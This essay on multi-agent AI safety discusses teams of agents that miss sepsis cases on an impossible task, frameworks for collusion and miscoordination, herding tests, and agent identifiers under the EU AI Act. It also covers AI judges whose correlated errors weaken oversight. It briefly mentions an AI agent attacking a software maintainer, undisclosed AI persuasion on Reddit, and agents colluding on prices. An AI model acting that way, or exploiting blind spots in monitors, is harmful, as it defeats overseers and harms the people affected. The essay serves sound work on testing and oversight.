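Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine agents running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to either miss fatal cases or exceed the budget.

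Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight coders. On Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6. The second job was to build a news recommender that balanced limiting misinformation against getting views. On that job, Mythos had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another job.

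On the sepsis job, team members were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they noticed fewer of its failures. When they did notice one, they were less likely to fix it if it lay outside their own part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences in testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the gap. That estimate may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had been told how each run ended. On the recommender job, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

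These agents shared a goal and had no reputations to protect, so they were a team rather than a community. The problem could be worse on a platform with many operators, where it may be nobody's job to check the combined result.

### Two frameworks for the risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as the sepsis teams did. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

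They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- some agents know things that others don't
- small changes to a few agents or links can change a whole network
- competition or training can favour bad behaviour
- agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops
- agents may be unable to make believable promises or earn trust
- groups can develop abilities or goals that no member has
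- attackers can exploit the connections between agents.

Herding doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of failure, because agents that follow a false majority may have no goals at stake. It has more to do with networks and feedback loops. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, while conflict and collusion persist because they benefit the agents involved. By the same reasoning, changing what agents see may be enough to prevent herding, since an agent usually gains nothing by following a mistaken majority. But a seller who buys fake ratings profits from them, and will look for a way around any such change.

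Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, have a different concern. They argue that an AI able to do everything people routinely do might first appear as a network of specialised agents, and that people might not recognise it at once. Their proposal has four layers of defence:

1. a market for agents, separated from the open internet by monitored gateways
2. minimum safety standards for every agent that enters
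3. monitoring of the whole network, with human overseers who can intervene
4. outside rules on liability, insurance and the concentration of power.

This is a design for future networks, and its main parts are untested. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that a market for agents is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, but that every channel to the outside can also let harm through. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds that people often can't supervise such a market in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so the limits have to be in place beforehand.

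### Testing whole groups

A group that starts evenly split may look safe and still get stuck on a wrong answer once a majority holds it. Population-level evaluation, which means testing a group of interacting agents as a whole, therefore has to vary the starting majority. In their main example, De Marzo and colleagues ran a group of 50 agents 25 times from each of seven starting points. An operator could adapt this design as follows:

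1. Choose 20 yes-or-no questions from the agents' real work that have known answers, such as whether a code change contains a security flaw.
2. Ask each agent alone, to get a baseline without any social influence.
3. Form groups of 50 in which 5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of agents start with the wrong answer. Let one agent at a time answer again, seeing whatever the real platform would show it, until there have been 500 answers.
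4. Run 25 separate copies of the group, or parallel worlds, from each starting point.
5. For each starting point, report how many worlds ended with a wrong majority and how much the worlds differed.

The spread matters because average accuracy can hide cases where every agent is wrong. If all agents end up right in half the worlds and all end up wrong in the other half, average accuracy is 50%. It is also 50% if the agents in every world stay evenly divided, but then the overseer can at least see that the question is disputed.

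The plan needs 7 × 25 × 500 = 87,500 model calls per question. Suppose each call reads 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 100, and the model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Each question then costs about $130, and all 20 cost about $2,600. A reasoning model that writes 2,000 tokens per call at the same prices would bring the total to about $19,000. Actual prices vary widely, but a company that runs thousands of agents can afford either total.

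An operator can reduce the cost of running full groups by first screening questions with single agents. Showing single agents 21 invented majorities, 100 times each, takes 2,100 calls per question, or about $3. The fitted conformity rule then predicts which questions could trap a group, and the operator can run full groups on those. The screening would miss problems that come from conversation or memory, so a few full runs on the other questions are still worthwhile.

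Rare failures are more expensive to find. If none of the 25 worlds fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, an operator needs about 300 worlds without a failure, which costs $225 per starting point at the first set of prices.

Not every test has to use yes-or-no questions. Hashemi and colleagues' rerun of Music Lab used about 26,000 calls per model, because each agent answered two prompts. For communities that include people, Han and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the share of AI agents, how transparent they are and whether they coordinate. People have to be recruited and paid, so these experiments can cover far fewer worlds.

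A good test result can also become outdated. When Moltbook told its agents to visit more often, results from the old schedule might have been of little use for predicting how the agents would behave under the new one. On real platforms, agents from rival companies meet. Hammond and colleagues point out that these companies may have to test their agents together but may be reluctant to share commercially sensitive information. They suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests.

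### Changing what agents see

Platforms can also try to prevent herding. Few of the obvious changes have been through a controlled test with agents.

| Change | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide vote counts | Tested on agents and people | Removes useful warnings too |
| Show counts but don't sort by them | Tested on agents; human evidence is less direct | Counts still influence choices |
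| Delay the counts | Proposed, but untested on agents | Early users get no help |
| Collect judgements before showing others' | Tested on people; only partly on agents | Agents may abandon a right answer later |
| Mix models | Tested on agents for shared errors, but not for herding | Different models make many of the same mistakes |
| Slow the spread of posts | Used on Moltbook, but without a controlled test | May only postpone the same result |

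Hiding counts has the best support. In the rerun of Music Lab, all 13 models chose differently when agents could see counts than when they chose independently. Sorting the songs by count increased this shift in 12 of the 13 models, and its average size rose by 65%. A platform that wants to keep showing counts could therefore start by not sorting by them. Hiding them altogether has a drawback, because a buyer who can't see past ratings can't see that a seller has cheated others.

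As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that prediction markets reveal traders' combined positions only after a delay. The example of the two cup suppliers shows why this could work. When hints were right 70% of the time and buyers followed their own in a tie, the crowd was wrong about 16% of the time. Hiding the first ten orders and then revealing them all at once would cut this to about 6%. However, the first ten buyers would have to choose without seeing one another's orders, and the gain would shrink if all ten ran on the same model and misread the same clause in a contract.

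Collecting judgements before agents see each other's answers has a similar purpose. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing others' answers reduced the variety of opinion that makes crowds of people accurate. This may not be enough for agents, because in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models that had answered first often gave up a correct answer once their peers unanimously contradicted it. A platform should therefore count the first answers, or at least keep them on record, instead of letting later answers replace them.

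Begin and colleagues found that mixing models reduces shared errors to some extent. It is unclear whether it also reduces herding, because the large experiments put only one model in each group. Agents running on different models can still follow the same count.

Slowing agents down is the change least certain to help. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers", which would automatically limit how often agents can act, or pause a whole market, when activity rises suddenly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too fast. But in the conformity model, slowing every agent equally delays a group's wrong answer without changing it. A pause helps only if someone uses the time to check the facts or remove fake accounts.

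### Identifiers, records and duties to disclose

When an agent causes harm, someone has to be able to find out who runs it. Hammond and colleagues draw on work by Alan Chan and others, including a 2025 paper on infrastructure for AI agents, which compares what agents need with the shared protocols that made the internet possible. Examples of this infrastructure include identifiers for agents, ways to undo their actions and systems for reporting incidents. Companies will probably build the parts that make agents more useful, such as ways to communicate, but they have less reason to pay for incident reporting. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments may need to support incident reporting.

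Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring each agent to have an identifier before it can enter. Others couldn't forge the identifier, and it would be tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Any agents it helped create would need one too. A tamper-proof log would record transactions and decisions. This would make Sybil attacks much harder, because one owner's 300 accounts would visibly belong to that owner. However, an owner could still pay 300 other people to register agents.

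In the Matplotlib case, the public record wasn't enough to determine whether the operator had ordered the attack. A log would have to include the operator's private instructions to show this.

Knowing the operator's name also doesn't settle who must pay for the harm. A person is often legally liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. According to Hammond and colleagues, an agent's developer and user may both avoid liability if neither intended the harm or should have expected it. Courts have had few chances to decide what people should expect of agents. When several agents contribute to a harm, courts could use the existing rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full amount from any one of those responsible.

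The law has gone furthest on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A further duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect took effect on 2 December for systems already on the market before August. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, will not apply until December 2027.

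According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), Article 50 requires an agent that may deal with people to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This includes coding agents and bots on social networks, even if they are free and open-source. Shambaugh already knew that his attacker was an AI agent, but knowing whom it was acting for would have helped him.

The rules leave several gaps:

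- **Private operators.** The duty to build in disclosure falls on the supplier, and the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal activity. It may be hard to say who the supplier is when a hobbyist assembles an agent from free software and a rented model.
- **Agents among themselves.** Exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach people are outside the rule. Buyers' agents could therefore herd on a marketplace without any duty to disclose.
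- **Human review.** The rule doesn't cover AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The Zurich researchers, who said they had reviewed their Reddit comments, might therefore not have had to disclose.

Companies have less room to avoid the rules. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a company keeps its legal duties as the user of an AI system even if contractors run it.

All this reduces anonymity. Someone who uses an agent to ask about an illness or report wrongdoing may have good reasons not to give a name. If the agent has to disclose whom it acts for, strangers may learn more than they need to. A register of agents' owners would also be a target for hackers, and its keeper might protect it no better than Moltbook protected its database. Disclosure can be a disadvantage even when no name is involved, because people in the bargaining experiment offered less to partners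 labelled as AI.

One answer is to let operators prove their identity without publishing it. A trusted body could check who the operator is, issue a credential showing only that a real, accountable person is behind the agent, and reveal the name only under a court order. Friedman and Resnick proposed similar certificates for people, and both schemes have the weakness that everyone depends on the issuer. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold verified information about agents. Platforms could also match the requirement to the risk, asking for a verified operator before an agent can spend money or post in bulk, but not when it only asks a question.

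### When agents judge agents

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so operators increasingly use AI judges. A panel of judges seems safer than one. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and a majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

If they always agree, the panel is right only 80% of the time, and four of the five add nothing.

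Real panels fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

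Suppose all five panel members share a single judgement in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.39. The majority is right in 80% of the cases where they share a judgement and 94% of the others, or about 89% overall.

Kohli's panel did worse than this simple model suggests. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best single judge (71.8%), while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. To get that gain, an operator would need to know in advance which judge was best.

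Using models from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors.

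Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the correlation was 0.44 on a different test, where judges chose the better of two answers and the right choice was fixed in advance. An earlier study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions.

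Judges also lose independence when they see one another's verdicts. If the five judges vote in turn, they can start a cascade, as the cup buyers did. Once the first two agree, the other three follow. A 5–0 verdict then gives only as much evidence as two votes, even if the judges' private opinions are independent, and is right with probability 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the judges had voted in secret, a 5–0 verdict would be right 99.9% of the time. Secret voting is an easy improvement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share from the start.

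An overseer should be careful with unanimous verdicts, because Kohli's nine judges were still wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed. It may be better to use three judges instead of nine and spend the savings on people who check a random sample of cases, including unanimous ones. By Kohli's estimate, ten people's answers to the same questions were worth four to six independent votes.

Reviewers inside a team have had mixed results too. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap with single agents, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis job, this raised the share of cases caught by an average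 of 26 percentage points across the models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. The same combination was the most reliable remedy on the recommender, though teams on Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of a single agent.

A community can't copy this directly, because rival operators won't let one agent rewrite everyone's work. A platform's moderator comes closest to such a role. A single overseer also has its own blind spots, especially if it runs on the same model as the agents it oversees.

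This is also a problem for the four-layer proposal. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers are robust only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. But they would use AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract and an AI overseer to decide whether it should lose its deposit. If those systems make the same mistakes as the agents in the market, several layers could fail at once.

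### Would ordinary safety work be enough?

A sceptic could argue, with some evidence, that safe individual agents and ordinary moderation already solve most of the problem. The gap between teams and single agents was sometimes only 1 or 3 percentage points. More capable models herded less on songs, and when a model leaned strongly towards one opinion, groups of its agents returned to that opinion wherever they started. Moltbook's most obvious problems were spam, bulk accounts and an unprotected database, which platforms already have ways to handle. The best fix for the sepsis teams was to put someone in charge, as managers have long done.

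The argument is weaker when the harm comes from a pattern across many posts or accounts. Moderators usually judge one post or account at a time, and a hundred polite reviews that repeat the same early mistake may not break any rule. Moderators also have to recognise AI accounts, and those on r/changemyview did not recognise the Zurich ones. As for relying on safe individual agents, the most capable model in the team experiments had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on another. An operator can't know which kind of job it has without running the group.

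The sceptic is probably right about most of the harm so far, which came from identifiable accounts and poor security. This supports fixing those problems before building a sealed market for agents, but it doesn't justify skipping a group test that may cost only a few thousand dollars.
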